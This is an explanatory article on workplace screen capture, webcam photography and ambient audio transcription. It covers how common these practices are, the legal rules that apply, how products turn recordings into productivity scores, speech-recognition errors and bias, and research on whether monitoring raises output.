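# Screen capture, webcam photographs and ambient audio recording of employees: privacy, consent and power at work

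## What is recorded, by whom and for what purpose

Employee monitoring means collecting information about what workers do, usually to manage them, assess them or protect the business. It includes time clocks, door passes and supervisors who walk the floor. In recent years a more intimate kind has spread, especially in office work and remote jobs. Some employers save screenshots of a worker's screen, photograph the worker through the laptop's camera, or transcribe speech near a device, and then have AI analyse the results. They do this with monitoring software, which critics call "bossware".

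Employers say they record employees for reasons ranging from catching data theft to measuring effort. Whether those reasons justify the recording depends heavily on what the software keeps.

### Three forms of recording

Screen capture means saving images or video of a worker's display, at intervals or continuously. The picture holds whatever is open: a spreadsheet, a customer's medical record, a bank statement that the worker looked at over lunch. Employers have long kept logs of who emailed whom and when, and many can also read the messages. An email archive mostly holds what people sent or received, but a screen capture can also hold an angry draft that the worker decided not to send, along with the words of colleagues and clients who have no capture software on their own machines.

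In webcam photography, the computer's camera takes pictures of the worker at set or random intervals. CCTV, an older technology, uses a fixed camera to record whoever passes through a space such as a shop floor or loading bay, whereas a webcam points at one person's face from half a metre away. When that person works at home, the pictures also show a bedroom or kitchen, and sometimes a child.

Ambient audio transcription records the speech around a device and turns it into text, without a separate decision to record each conversation. Call recording is narrower because it starts and stops with a call on a business line, and the caller often hears an announcement first. Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* describes Burger King's "Patty", an AI chatbot in staff headsets that tracks whether cashiers leave out "please" and "thank you". This comes close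 to ambient transcription, although a program can detect a phrase without keeping a transcript.

All three forms keep content, meaning that someone can later see, read or hear what the worker did. Much monitoring software collects only activity data, such as login times, the number of keystrokes and how long each application was in front. A manager can learn from this data that someone typed for forty minutes, but not what they typed. Tracking the pace of work often needs no content either. In a 2022–2023 survey, *Exposure to Workplace Surveillance among California Workers*, Mac, Yelin and colleagues found that 38% of Californians who had recently worked agreed that whoever they worked for tracked how quickly they completed tasks. A warehouse scanner can track this without saving words or images.

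Some records of activity also capture content. A program that stores which keys an employee presses, instead of just counting them, records the text of every message the employee types. A log of window titles shows which programs are in use, but it can also include the subject of a private email, such as "Re: biopsy results".

Researchers often use categories other than screen capture, webcam photographs and audio recording, which affects how their figures should be read. *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, sorts monitoring into three types. Physical monitoring tracks where workers are, mostly by CCTV, sensors and GPS. Time monitoring covers hours, entry and exit. Activity monitoring covers what people do with digital tools, including screens, keystrokes, calls, emails and visited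 websites. Using the same survey data, Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) found that physical monitoring is consistently associated with poorer working conditions, while activity monitoring shows only modest negative or neutral associations, and they warn against treating the two as one. Activity monitoring itself combines different practices, so an average across website logs and screen monitoring is weak evidence about screen capture alone. Webcam photographs don't fit well into either the physical or the activity type, because they are pictures of a worker's body taken through an office tool.

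### Who records, and why

In the most familiar situation, the employer installs monitoring software on computers it owns and decides what the software records and who sees it. The worker's choice is mostly whether to keep the job. The stated purpose is more often to protect systems and data than to manage performance, although the word "bossware" suggests otherwise. Management-Issues' *UK workplace surveillance study* (2025) reports on a 2025 poll of more than 900 managers by the Chartered Management Institute (CMI), a British professional body. In the poll, 53% supported monitoring online activity on employer-owned devices and 42% opposed it. Of the supporters, 56% said it helps to prevent misuse of systems and 55% said it protects sensitive data, but only 27% said it helps to manage performance and workload.

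Recording can also start with an employee or team that adopts a productivity assistant for its own convenience and records other people in the process. The typical case is an AI notetaker, which records, transcribes and summarises meetings, either as a visible participant or unseen on one person's device. Leaving it running all day, rather than switching it on for a particular meeting, is ambient audio transcription, whatever the product is called. The person who benefits from the recording has chosen it, but the others in the room may not know about it. Management may not know either, even if the transcripts end up in a company account.

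A newer purpose is to train AI software to carry out computer tasks by giving it examples of how people do them. Meta's recording programme is one example. Managers do not need to look at any individual worker's file for this, which removes some of the usual worries. A different worry is that workers are helping to build something that may later do part of their job.

The Joint Research Centre defines digital monitoring as collecting and processing information to influence and manage the people it comes from. By that definition, only the first situation is clearly monitoring. A colleague's notetaker and a set of training recordings fall outside it, at least until someone in charge uses them to judge a worker. A screen video recorded to train a model can later be used to support a dismissal.

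### From supervision to automated reading

Employers watched workers long before they had computers. A supervisor on the floor saw a good deal, but only while there, and the workers could see the supervisor too. Time clocks recorded attendance. Call centres also recorded what workers said, which was easy because the work already ran over a telephone line. Supervisors listened to a sample of the calls to coach and grade staff.

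The 2020 pandemic sent office workers home, where their managers could not see them. In *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work*, Hertel-Fernandez (2024) cites an estimate by the consultancy Gartner that the share of large businesses using electronic monitoring tools has doubled since the pandemic began, to about 60%. He also notes that private-sector research on the subject often lacks transparent methods, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the figure. Monitoring continued after the lockdowns ended. An Associated Press story, published by ABC News as *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know* (2026), describes employers that still track locations and task completion and access the cameras of work laptops and phones.

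For most of this history, employers could record more than people had time to review. An employer that takes a screenshot every five minutes from each of a hundred workers collects 9,600 images in an eight-hour day. Reviewing them at ten seconds each would take one person almost 27 hours, so in practice nobody looked at most screenshots. Cornelius König, a psychologist at Saarland University, told Scientific American that many companies "end up with terabytes of data on a drive somewhere" and no idea what to do with it.

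A stored screenshot used to be dangerous to a worker mainly if a manager already had a reason to look for it. That protection is disappearing because AI can read every image and every transcript. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that helps workers organise, told the Associated Press that employers can now assemble "dossiers" to punish workers or try to predict their behaviour.

### How common it is

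Monitoring in the broad sense is very common. Hertel-Fernandez surveyed 1,273 American workers in July 2024, and 68% reported at least one form of electronic monitoring some or all of the time. Cameras were reported by 45% and productivity tracking by 37%. Among those who regularly use a computer, tablet or smartphone for work, 52% said their employer monitors how they use it. Rates hardly varied with pay or education, but 82% of Black workers reported monitoring, compared with 65% of White workers, a gap that Hertel-Fernandez attributes to the occupations and industries in which they work. Because these figures are based on workers' perceptions, they can miss monitoring that employers don't disclose and include monitoring that workers wrongly assume exists.

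Managers report even more monitoring. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, surveyed over 6,000 mid-level managers in six of its members. According to figures in its *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, about 90% of firms in the United States use software to monitor workers, compared with an average of 67% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain and 32% in Japan. The American figure is higher than Hertel-Fernandez's partly because it includes any firm that uses at least one such tool, even if most of the firm's staff never encounter it. The OECD also counts basic tools, such as software that records working time or the completion of tasks, and its list of monitoring tools has no entry for screen capture or webcam photographs.

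The most direct figure for screen capture comes from the CMI's British poll, in which 14% reported the recording of screen activity. The Guardian took this to mean one in seven employers, but it is unclear from the published figures whether the 14% refers to all organisations or only to those that monitor. There is some reason to suspect the latter, since 39% reported tracking of login times, while only 36% said their organisation monitors on-site staff and fewer said so of hybrid or remote staff. If so, the true share of all organisations is nearer one in twenty.

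CMI's *Highlights* (2025) reports that a third of UK employers use bossware, but the institute polled managers, and large employers have more managers, which may skew the figure towards them. ITPro's *The rise of 'bossware' means workers have nowhere to hide from management* adds that nearly as many managers did not know what tracking their organisation did, so the figure could instead be too low.

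These figures also do not establish a steep rise. The law blog Employment Law Worldview (2026) compares the third with one in five in 2023 and concludes that uptake is increasing quickly. But the earlier figure, as the Guardian reported, came from the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data-protection regulator, which had asked people whether they thought an employer was monitoring them. Managers describing their organisations and workers describing their suspicions would give different answers even in the same year.

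Elsewhere in Europe, the comparable figures for ordinary employees are low. In the Joint Research Centre's survey, which covered all 27 EU countries in 2024 and 2025, 37% of workers reported automatic monitoring of their hours and 14% reported monitoring through cameras, mostly CCTV. Around 10% or fewer reported monitoring of computer use, which includes screens. By contrast, half of the people surveyed by Eurofound, the EU's agency for living and working conditions, who find their work through online platforms reported screen surveillance, according to its *Algorithmic control*.

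Audio recording is even harder to measure. The OECD's list includes software that monitors the content or tone of conversations, calls or emails. According to TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a statement by the trade-union body that advises the OECD, 55% of American firms use such software, against 6% in the European countries and 8% in Japan. Because this category includes ordinary call recording and email scanning, the share of firms that transcribe speech around a device must be smaller, by an unknown amount. Recording by colleagues barely appears in the statistics. The Joint Research Centre puts transcription at 28% among European workers' uses of AI, but does not distinguish dictated memos from meetings.

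There is no trustworthy figure for how common webcam photography of employees is. Vendors of monitoring software publish figures, but they have a product to sell. Monitoring in general is very widespread, but evidence from Britain and the EU suggests that only a minority of employers record content. Surveys do not establish whether this is also true in the United States.

### The legal vocabulary

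In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data, meaning information about identifiable people. A screenshot from a named worker's computer is personal data about that worker and about any colleague whose message appears in it. Anyone who uses such data needs one of six legal bases: the person's consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life, a public task, or the "legitimate interests" of the organisation where the person's own interests and rights do not outweigh them. Employers who monitor workers tend to rely on legitimate interests. Becky White, a data-protection solicitor whom Management-Issues quotes on the British version of the law, gives IT security and operational efficiency as examples of such interests.

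Besides having a legal basis, the employer must write an impact assessment, an analysis of the dangers to the people concerned, before any high-risk use. Under the rule of purpose limitation, the employer may not use data collected for one stated purpose for an incompatible one. Stricter conditions apply to health data and to biometric data that identify a person, such as a voiceprint, a numerical description of a voice that software uses to recognise the speaker.

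Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and is considering further rules on workplace monitoring. In the Department for Business and Trade's *Consultation on proposals regarding safeguarding the use of workplace monitoring technologies* (2026), which closed on 30 September, ministers suggested a statutory code of practice, a duty to consult unions or elected representatives, and plain guidance.

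The GDPR requires European employers to have a legal basis before they start recording, and the United States has no general counterpart to it. The OECD describes the American approach to such software as a patchwork of agency enforcement and state and local rules, and Hertel-Fernandez notes that in most contexts American employers need not even disclose that they use these systems. American workers who object to being recorded usually have to find a rule that prohibits it.

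## How recordings are made and turned into judgements about a worker

A manager who uses monitoring software often sees a score or a coloured timeline before seeing any recording. The software produces this summary from the recordings in several steps, and the employer chooses the settings for most of them. An error at any step can carry through to the summary, where it is hard to notice.

### From the screen to a score

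Screen capture usually runs on a timer. The time-tracking program Hubstaff takes one, two or three screenshots at random moments in every ten minutes, according to the company's *How to change screenshot frequency*. The random timing means a worker cannot tidy the screen just before each one. Hubstaff captures every active monitor, so a second monitor doubles the number of screenshots. Workers cannot log their time with screenshots turned off, so anyone whose pay depends on logged hours has little choice but to accept them.

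Time Doctor, a similar product, takes a screenshot every three to thirty minutes. Teramind, which employers also use to catch data theft, captures the screen much more often. Teramind's *Configurations > Monitoring Profiles* gives a range of one to four frames per second, with a default of three, although the program captures fewer when nothing on the screen changes.

Webcam photography works the same way. Time Doctor's *Overview of the Advanced Settings Page* lists webcam shots at intervals the employer selects, but the company enables them only on request. Yaware, another time tracker, has offered them at intervals of three minutes or more, with a default of five. Teramind's camera setting instead logs when an employee's webcam is on and which application is using it.

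| Product | What it captures | Setting | Images in an eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubstaff | Screen | 1–3 per ten minutes | 48–144 per monitor |
| Time Doctor | Screen | Every 3–30 minutes | 16–160 |
| Yaware | Screen and webcam | Every 5 minutes by default, 3 at the most frequent | 96–160 of each |
| Teramind | Screen, as video | 3 frames per second by default | Up to 86,400 |

An employer using Teramind can also save video only from the minutes before and after a worker breaks a "behaviour rule" the employer has written, such as a ban on copying customer files to a USB stick. This reduces what the employer stores, but a manager can still watch the screen live at other times. The employer also chooses between a "revealed" version of the program and a "stealth" version that is hidden from the worker.

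Some products remove part of the picture before anyone sees it. Hubstaff can blur screenshots on the worker's computer before uploading them, and nobody can reverse the blur. Teramind blacks out the windows of applications and websites that the employer has listed, but anything the employer did not think to list stays visible. Even when an employer exempts private browsing, Teramind blacks out the window and ignores the keystrokes but still logs the full web address. The address of a search page usually contains the search terms, so a worker who looks up "divorce lawyer" in a private window may leave those words in the log.

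Next, software reads the image. Optical character recognition turns the letters in a picture into text, so an employer can search months of screens for a name or phrase. A vision-language model, which takes an image and a written instruction and produces text, can also describe a chart or a half-finished design. Software then infers something about the worker from either kind of output, such as that they are "idle", "distracted" or, much more doubtfully, "stressed".

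The oldest way to infer idleness is to count the minutes since the last keystroke or mouse movement, without using images. Teramind lets the employer choose the number of minutes, with separate settings for reports and alerts. In the company's own example, an employer sets reports to count idleness after thirty minutes and an alert rule to trigger after ten. An employee who read a contract for fifteen minutes without touching the keyboard or mouse would trigger the alert, but the report would show no idle time.

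Input counts are also easy to inflate. The Chrome version of Hubstaff measures activity in blocks of fifteen seconds, so four clicks a minute, one in each block, produce a score of 100%.

Newer programs grade what is on the screen. ScreenJournal, a tracker for Mac and Windows computers, captures the screen, reads the titles and text on it, and divides the day into segments. Each segment gets a score from 1 (distraction) to 5 (highly productive), according to ScreenJournal's *What is recorded*. The employer can define these scores in ordinary English, and changing the definitions changes what counts as good work for everyone they cover. *Productivity prompt* explains how to write the definitions and supplies templates. The template for software engineers gives 5 to writing code, 3 to reading the technology forum Hacker News and 1 to personal shopping.

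The software then adds up the segments. ScreenJournal's *Activity timeline & ranking* describes a daily productivity percentage, a count of how often the worker switched between applications, a "focus ratio" (the fraction of the day with a score of 4 or 5), and a weekly leaderboard of the whole organisation. The standard legend puts "research" at 3, so an analyst who spent a whole day on research would have a focus ratio of zero.

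Managers can read the software's reason for a score and correct a segment of the timeline, and the correction influences how the software scores that employee in future. The worker sees the same timeline but has to ask the manager to change it. Mistakes that make a worker look bad therefore last until somebody complains, and the software's scores gradually come to reflect one manager's idea of "productive".

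Some scores also set off alerts. ScreenJournal's *Glossary* gives prolonged distraction, abusive treatment of a customer and suspicious use of an application as examples, and the employer decides whether the employee gets the alert too. An employer can also switch on "force tracking", which removes the worker's pause button. ScreenJournal's *Desktop policy overview* recommends leaving such features off at first, to set a baseline that "won't make your team uncomfortable on day one", and making the settings stricter later, so workers can't reliably judge from the first week what the software will do a year later.

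### Storage on the device and on servers

Recordings can stay on the worker's computer or go to a server run by the employer or the vendor. Shadow, a meeting assistant that individuals install, takes screenshots every few seconds and stores them only on the user's computer. This keeps other people from looking through them unless the user shares them, but the screenshots are easy to lose, and a thief who gets into the laptop can see them.

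Software that an employer installs often stores recordings on the worker's computer only temporarily and uploads them to a server. ScreenJournal's *On-device storage* says that, by default, its tracker keeps recordings on the computer for three days and uses at most five gigabytes. These limits apply only to the local copy. According to ScreenJournal, recordings that have already been uploaded stay in the manager's dashboard whatever local limits the employer chooses. An employer who tells workers "we delete after three days" may therefore mean only the copy on their computers.

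Taking a laptop offline does not necessarily stop the recording. The stealth version of Teramind keeps recording the screen offline and by default stores up to 24 hours of footage. This limit counts time recorded rather than time elapsed, so the stored footage can include material from several days earlier.

Storing recordings on a server lets managers view them from anywhere and search across many employees at once. It also makes deletion depend on the server's settings. Firms that run Teramind on their own premises can set it to erase screen recordings after a chosen number of days, but those that run it on Amazon's cloud have to arrange deletion in Amazon's storage service.

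Monitoring software can delete its video and still keep a record of what was on a worker's screen. ScreenJournal's *Recording modes* describes a default mode in which the tracker analyses the screen, then discards the footage but keeps the scores and searchable text, which can include the contents of a document the worker had open. Another mode saves video only of segments with a score of 1 or 2. ScreenJournal presents this as a middle ground because it does not retain hours of focused work, but it leaves the employer with an archive of each worker's worst-rated moments. A worker accused of slacking would have no footage of their better-rated work to use in reply.

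### From speech to searchable text

Audio goes through a similar chain, and the first step is deciding when to record. Teramind lets an employer limit recording to times when particular applications, such as Zoom, are using the microphone. If the employer doesn't specify any applications, Teramind records continuously, even when no application is using the microphone. ScreenJournal has audio switched off by default, and if an employer turns it on, it records only while a meeting application is in the foreground and using the microphone.

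A speech detector then picks out the stretches that seem to contain a voice, and a speech recogniser turns them into words. Next, the software separates the speakers, a step called diarisation. At this stage it can label them "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2" without identifying them.

Software can identify a speaker by comparing the voice with a voiceprint. The transcript from a Microsoft Teams meeting room shows the names of people who have set up a voice profile and numbers for everyone else. In other programs, one employee can create a voiceprint of another. In Colibri, a meeting recorder, a user clicks to tag one phrase of more than two seconds for each speaker, and the program uses it as a voiceprint to recognise that person in later conversations. OpenWhispr matches voices to voiceprints on the user's own computer, so the voice data does not have to reach a vendor. Software can also name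 speakers without voiceprints by using the participant list of the video call.

A language model can then write a summary, and a search tool can look through many meetings at once. PC Gamer's *As if your work meetings weren't already fun enough* describes an agent from Otter that records what people say in a meeting, answers questions aloud, and can consult all of a company's earlier recorded meetings. A manager can therefore look up a remark years later, when the colleagues who heard it may have forgotten it.

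Products differ in whether they keep audio after transcribing it. Wispr Flow's *Control how long Notetaker keeps your meeting data* gives a retention period of seven days for uploaded audio. Granola, an AI notetaker, sends audio to a transcription provider as people talk and saves no audio file. Not saving the audio protects people from having their voices replayed, but it also removes the best evidence of a transcription mistake. If the transcript contains "I can sign off on that" and the worker remembers saying "can't", there is no recording to check.

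### Notetakers, wearables and headsets

People can object to a recording only if they know about it, and recording devices vary a great deal in how visible they are.

Otter's notetaker joins a video call as a participant, so everyone can see it in the list. According to *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026), by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, once an employee gives Otter access to their calendar, it joins all of their meetings, even those they have declined. It also emails notes to the other attendees, which prompts them to sign up too. If an administrator later withdraws the access, Otter keeps what it has already collected.

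The Granola app runs on one person's device and captures sound directly from the computer, so no bot joins the call. The company presents this as a courtesy, comparing a meeting bot to a "creepy third party" in the corner of every call, but acknowledges that others can't automatically see its app. The app can notify them with a chat message and a video watermark. According to Barnes & Thornburg, both were off by default in August 2026, shortly after a class action over the design began.

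Granola starts transcribing only after someone opens a note, so it is not normally ambient transcription. It is less reliable at stopping. Signals such as fifteen minutes without new audio make it stop, but it may carry on transcribing if sound continues after an unscheduled call ends. A user who forgets to press stop may therefore record a conversation that nobody meant to record. Granola also captures all the sound the computer plays, so music and other audio can end up in the notes.

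Wearable recorders, such as a pendant or a badge with a microphone, can pick up a chat at the coffee machine, a union conversation in the car park or a customer at the counter. The other people present have no participant list to check, as they might on a call, and may not know what the device's small light means, if it has one. The wearer also has to remember to switch the device off, whereas software can detect when a call ends.

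Durbin (2026), in *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets*, reported a trial of Burger King's headset assistant, "Patty", in 500 American restaurants. Patty tracks polite key words and can report them to managers. It also answers questions about recipes and raises an alert when an ingredient runs low. The company told Durbin that Patty is for coaching and is "not about scoring individuals". According to the Deseret News (2026), Patty starts when a customer pulls into the drive-thru and stops when the interaction ends, so it does not cover talk between orders.

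That limit makes Patty less intrusive than a badge that records all day, but it depends on a setting the company can change. The worker wears the same microphone before, during and after the customer's visit, and cannot hear any difference if the company later extends the recording period.

### What transcription gets wrong, and for whom

The usual measure of a transcript's accuracy is its word error rate. Researchers count the words the software replaced, left out or added, and divide the total by the number of words spoken. A rate of 30% means about three errors for every ten spoken words. The measure counts all errors equally, so leaving out an "um" counts as much as turning "can't" into "can".

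Current transcription software makes almost no mistakes when one person reads aloud in a standard American accent. Meetings are much harder to transcribe. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026) tested several current systems on recordings with more than one speaker. The best, ElevenLabs' Scribe v2, had an error rate of 30% on clean audio and 36% on noisy audio. Another commercial system, Deepgram's Nova-3, had error rates of 32% on clean audio and 83% on CHiME-6, a collection of dinner-party recordings from distant microphones. Audio from a microphone left open in a kitchen is more like these recordings than like one person reading aloud.

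Speech recognition systems make more errors with some groups of speakers than with others. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) cites a 2020 study by Koenecke and colleagues that tested five commercial systems and found average error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap remained when people from both groups said identical phrases, which suggests that it comes from how the systems process sound rather than from differences in vocabulary.

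Error rates have fallen since then, but differences between groups remain. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) compared software from Apple, Amazon, Google and IBM on speakers from the American Pacific Northwest. The average error rate was 15% for white speakers, 20% for African American speakers, 21% for Yakama (Native American) speakers and 23% for Mexican American speakers. The choice of vendor mattered as much as the speaker's background. Amazon's rates ranged from 7% to 13%, while IBM's reached 35% for Mexican Americans.

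These gaps do not always narrow as newer systems are released. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025. In each of eight sets of recordings, they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that the systems handled worst. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26, for Vietnamese English. It narrowed reliably over time in only two of the eight sets, and some accents fared far worse in a newer system than in an older one. Metzger and colleagues attribute this to the tests that developers use, which always include standard American English but often leave out other accents.

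If a headset's speech recognition misses "thank you" more often from a cashier with a Vietnamese accent, that cashier will look less polite than a colleague who says it just as often. Burger King plans to treat key words like this as one signal among many, which would reduce the effect but not remove it.

Speech recognition software can also transcribe words that nobody said. Whisper, a free OpenAI recogniser that many other tools build on, can produce fluent sentences from a recording without speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a test in which one version did so for 40.3% of such recordings. Most of the invented text was harmless, such as repeated acknowledgements or phrases that sound like subtitles. The paper also cites a 2024 finding by Koenecke and colleagues that about 1% of Whisper's transcripts of actual speech contained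 invented material. Roughly 38% of those inventions were potentially harmful or misleading.

Developers can reduce the problem. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) adjusted Whisper's internal signals and cut its rate of invented text on their own speechless recordings from 87% to 27%. Newer systems also invent text. In the tests for *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), four other recognisers wrote text for between 25% and 36% of files that contained only noise, against 4.5% for the paper's own system. These percentages depend heavily on which noises the researchers chose, and a good speech detector would keep many such recordings from reaching the recogniser. Some people also face a higher risk than others. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) notes that invented text is more common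 when speakers make long pauses, which are a symptom of the language disorder aphasia.

A transcript can also attribute correctly transcribed words to the wrong person. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) measured how much speaking time software missed, detected where there was none, or attributed to the wrong person in recordings of American public meetings. The rate was at most 6.8% in orderly council sessions, but 17–22% in a city whose committee meetings were noisier and had more people talking at once. *MS-Bench* (2026) examined moments when people talk over each other. The systems detected 71–93% of that speech, but attributed only 31–63% of it to the right person. They also mixed up people with similar voices more often, even when only one of them was talking.

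How much this matters depends on how the employer uses the transcript. In the noisy city, software still identified speakers' roles with 90.8% accuracy because it took a majority vote over several clips of each speaker. Averaging of this kind makes a transcript fairly safe for estimating who talks most in meetings. It doesn't help a manager establish whether a particular employee made a particular remark, and a disciplinary case usually depends on a single remark.

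### A worked example: forty remote workers

Suppose a firm has 40 remote staff on eight-hour shifts. It takes a screenshot every 30 seconds and a webcam photograph every three minutes, and it records audio through their microphones all day. The products above can do all of this. The screenshots are more frequent than on Hubstaff's standard settings and much less frequent than on Teramind's. The photographs match Yaware's shortest interval, and the audio matches what Teramind records when its microphone field is left empty.

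The firm collects 960 screenshots, 160 photographs and eight hours of audio from each worker every day, for a daily total of 38,400 screenshots, 6,400 photographs and 320 hours of audio. Nobody has time to review all of it, so the firm uses a classifier to look for idleness in the photographs.

The share of flags that are wrong depends on three numbers, which are assumed here and not measured from any product: 5% of the photographs show real idleness, the classifier flags 90% of those, and it wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Of a worker's 160 photographs a day, eight show real idleness, and the classifier flags 7.2 of them on average. It also flags about 3.0 of the other 152. Each worker therefore gets about ten flags a day, and about 30% of them are wrong. Across the firm, that makes more than 120 false flags a day, even though the classifier correctly judges 98% of the photographs of people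 working.

In general, if *p* is the share of photographs that show real idleness, *d* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of the rest that it wrongly flags, then the fraction of flags that are wrong is *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*]. The less a worker idles, the larger this fraction becomes, because there is less real idleness to find while the false flags hardly change:

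| Photographs that show real idleness | Correct flags a day | False flags a day | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.2 | 3.0 | 30% |
| 2% | 2.9 | 3.1 | 52% |
| 1% | 1.4 | 3.2 | 69% |
| None | 0 | 3.2 | 100% |

A manager who trusts each flag equally will therefore be most mistaken about the most diligent workers. Comparing workers' total flags works better, since someone with ten flags a day probably idles more than someone with three. But that holds only if the classifier makes mistakes at the same rate for everyone, and someone who reads a lot for work may well get more false flags than someone who types all day.

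The firm could require two flags in a row before it sends an alert. A worker who never idled would then get a false alert only about once in sixteen working days if mistakes were independent, but they are not. A person who leans back to read a long report looks much the same in the next few photographs, so a mistake about the first is likely to repeat, and long stretches of concentrated reading could produce the most convincing false alarms.

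Human review would help less than it seems, because the reviewer sees the same picture that the software misclassified, which shows a person with still hands looking away from the keyboard. The review would be quick, though, since the classifier reduces 6,400 photographs to about 410 flags, which someone could look through in a little over an hour at ten seconds each.

Audio recording has a similar problem. Suppose that six of a worker's eight hours contain no speech, that the software processes them in 30-second pieces, and that the speech detector wrongly detects speech in one piece in twenty. If the recogniser invents text for a quarter of those, each worker's transcript gains nine invented passages a day, and the firm's transcripts gain 360 in total. These rates are also assumptions. Most of the passages would be short phrases such as "thank you" or "okay", but the record would attribute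 them to a worker who never said them.

In such systems, "idle" describes how someone looks or how much they type, so even a classifier that never misread a photograph could label a working person idle. Reading on paper, thinking through a problem and talking on the phone can all produce still hands and an unchanging screen. The vendor ScreenJournal warns customers that its standard grading can mistake an engineer studying an error message, or a call-centre agent in the middle of a call, for someone doing nothing. It adds that most wrong scores come from undervaluing time spent reading and thinking, and advises employers to address this in their instructions. That may well improve the scores, but employers must then foresee every way their staff might work without appearing to.

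Simple measurements also leave out the reasons a task takes a long time. The Associated Press reported in Fortune (2026) that the employer of Lannie Duong, a pharmacist, tracked the length of her calls and appointments and asked in her evaluations why she took so long with each patient. Duong advised patients with chronic illnesses and often brought in interpreters for those who spoke little English.

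## The productivity argument and its evidence

People who think that recording employees makes a business more productive usually make one of two arguments. The supervision argument is that recording shows managers how much effort workers make, so they can reward or correct it and raise output. The memory argument is that AI software with access to everything said and done at a company can take over notes, handovers and routine work. The two need different evidence. A finding that monitored call-centre staff answer more calls, for example, wouldn't show that an AI assistant gets better by listening to them.

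### The supervision argument

The supervision argument has four premises:

1. What the software records shows how much effort a worker makes.
2. Managers act on it, by rewarding effort or correcting a lack of it.
3. Workers respond by producing more, and not just by looking busier.
4. The extra output is worth more than the software, the managers' time and any damage to morale.

The productivity argument usually rests on agency theory. An employer cannot write every detail of a job into a contract, so the worker has some room to coast, and monitoring reduces it. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) started from this theory in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* and predicted that monitored workers would perform better.

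The case for monitoring can also rest on hiring. *Worker Monitoring, Motivation, and Productivity*, a summary of research on remote work, suggests that managers may be more willing to hire people they know little about if software helps them spot shirking, although the software may also reduce motivation. Being hired would benefit those workers, but studies that compare monitored and unmonitored employees would miss this because everyone in them already has the job.

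### Activity and output

How well on-screen activity measures output depends on the job. For a clerk who types invoices into a database, keystrokes track output fairly closely, though a count of finished invoices would track it better. A software engineer's most valuable hour of the week may be spent deleting code or talking a colleague out of a bad plan. This is a problem for the supervision argument, because employers have most reason to watch activity when output is slow to appear or hard to credit to one person, and in those jobs activity is often a poor guide to output.

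Workers who know what the software counts can fake that activity. Daniel Ravid, a management researcher at the University of New Mexico, told Scientific American that some workers find workarounds. The magazine gives the example of tapping the keyboard now and then while reading a book at lunch. AI that grades screenshots is harder to fool than a keystroke counter, but leaving a plausible document open isn't difficult. Honest workers may also jiggle the mouse to avoid being wrongly flagged as idle, which wastes little time but makes the data less reliable.

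Monitoring does more harm when it leads good workers to change how they do the job. George Mason University's *Are salespeople more effective when they’re being monitored?* (2025) describes a company that began tracking its salespeople by GPS. The rollout was erratic, so researchers could compare monitored and unmonitored staff over the same period. Monitored salespeople visited more clients, stayed longer at each store and did a wider variety of tasks there. The value of their sales rose by about 4.75% over the earlier average. The top performers, however, sold less. They already had successful routines, but they too increased their visible activity to look good on the GPS.

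In this workforce, monitoring led some workers to produce more and others to do more for show. The company could tell the difference only because it had sales figures as well as GPS data; from the GPS data alone, its best salespeople would have seemed to improve.

Monitoring one part of a job can also make another part worse. Scientific American cites a 2020 study in which electronic monitoring made truck drivers less likely to exceed the daily limit on driving hours but more likely to crash. A plausible explanation is that drivers hurried to finish within the hours the device recorded.

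### What the studies find on average

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. Siegel and colleagues combined 233 results from 70 independent samples, the latest from 2022. They express each effect as a correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship.

| Outcome | Samples | People | Correlation with monitoring (95% interval) | Chance that a monitored worker scores higher |
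|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 32 | 9,497 | −.01 (−.06 to .03) | 49% |
| Stress | 34 | 8,194 | .11 (.05 to .17) | 56% |
| Job satisfaction | 16 | 3,258 | −.10 (−.16 to −.04) | 44% |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 11 | 2,815 | .09 (.02 to .16) | 55% |

The last column makes the correlations easier to picture. If half of a group is monitored, a correlation of *r* means that the two halves differ by 2*r*/√(1 − *r*²) standard deviations. For stress, this is about 0.22. If scores in both halves are bell-shaped with the same spread, a randomly chosen monitored worker would be more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one 56% of the time. For performance, the equivalent figure is close to 50%. Monitored workers also show slightly more counterproductive behaviour, which means breaking the organisation's norms, for example by deliberately working slowly or wasting its resources.

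These effects on workers are small, but Siegel and colleagues argue that they still matter because people may be monitored for hours a day over many years. That is reasonable, but the studies do not follow people for that long, and the harm could fade as workers get used to being monitored.

According to Scientific American, Ravid and colleagues' 2022 meta-analysis covered more than 23,000 people in laboratories, call centres, offices and police patrols, and also found no correlation between monitoring and performance. Monitoring of any type tended to raise stress. Workers who understood how their employer monitored them and would use the data were more satisfied and felt more fairly treated than workers who got little explanation. In *Electronic Monitoring at Work*, a review of several lines of research, König (2024) also judged the overall effect on performance to be neutral. The three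 reviews draw on overlapping literature, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement among three separate experiments would be.

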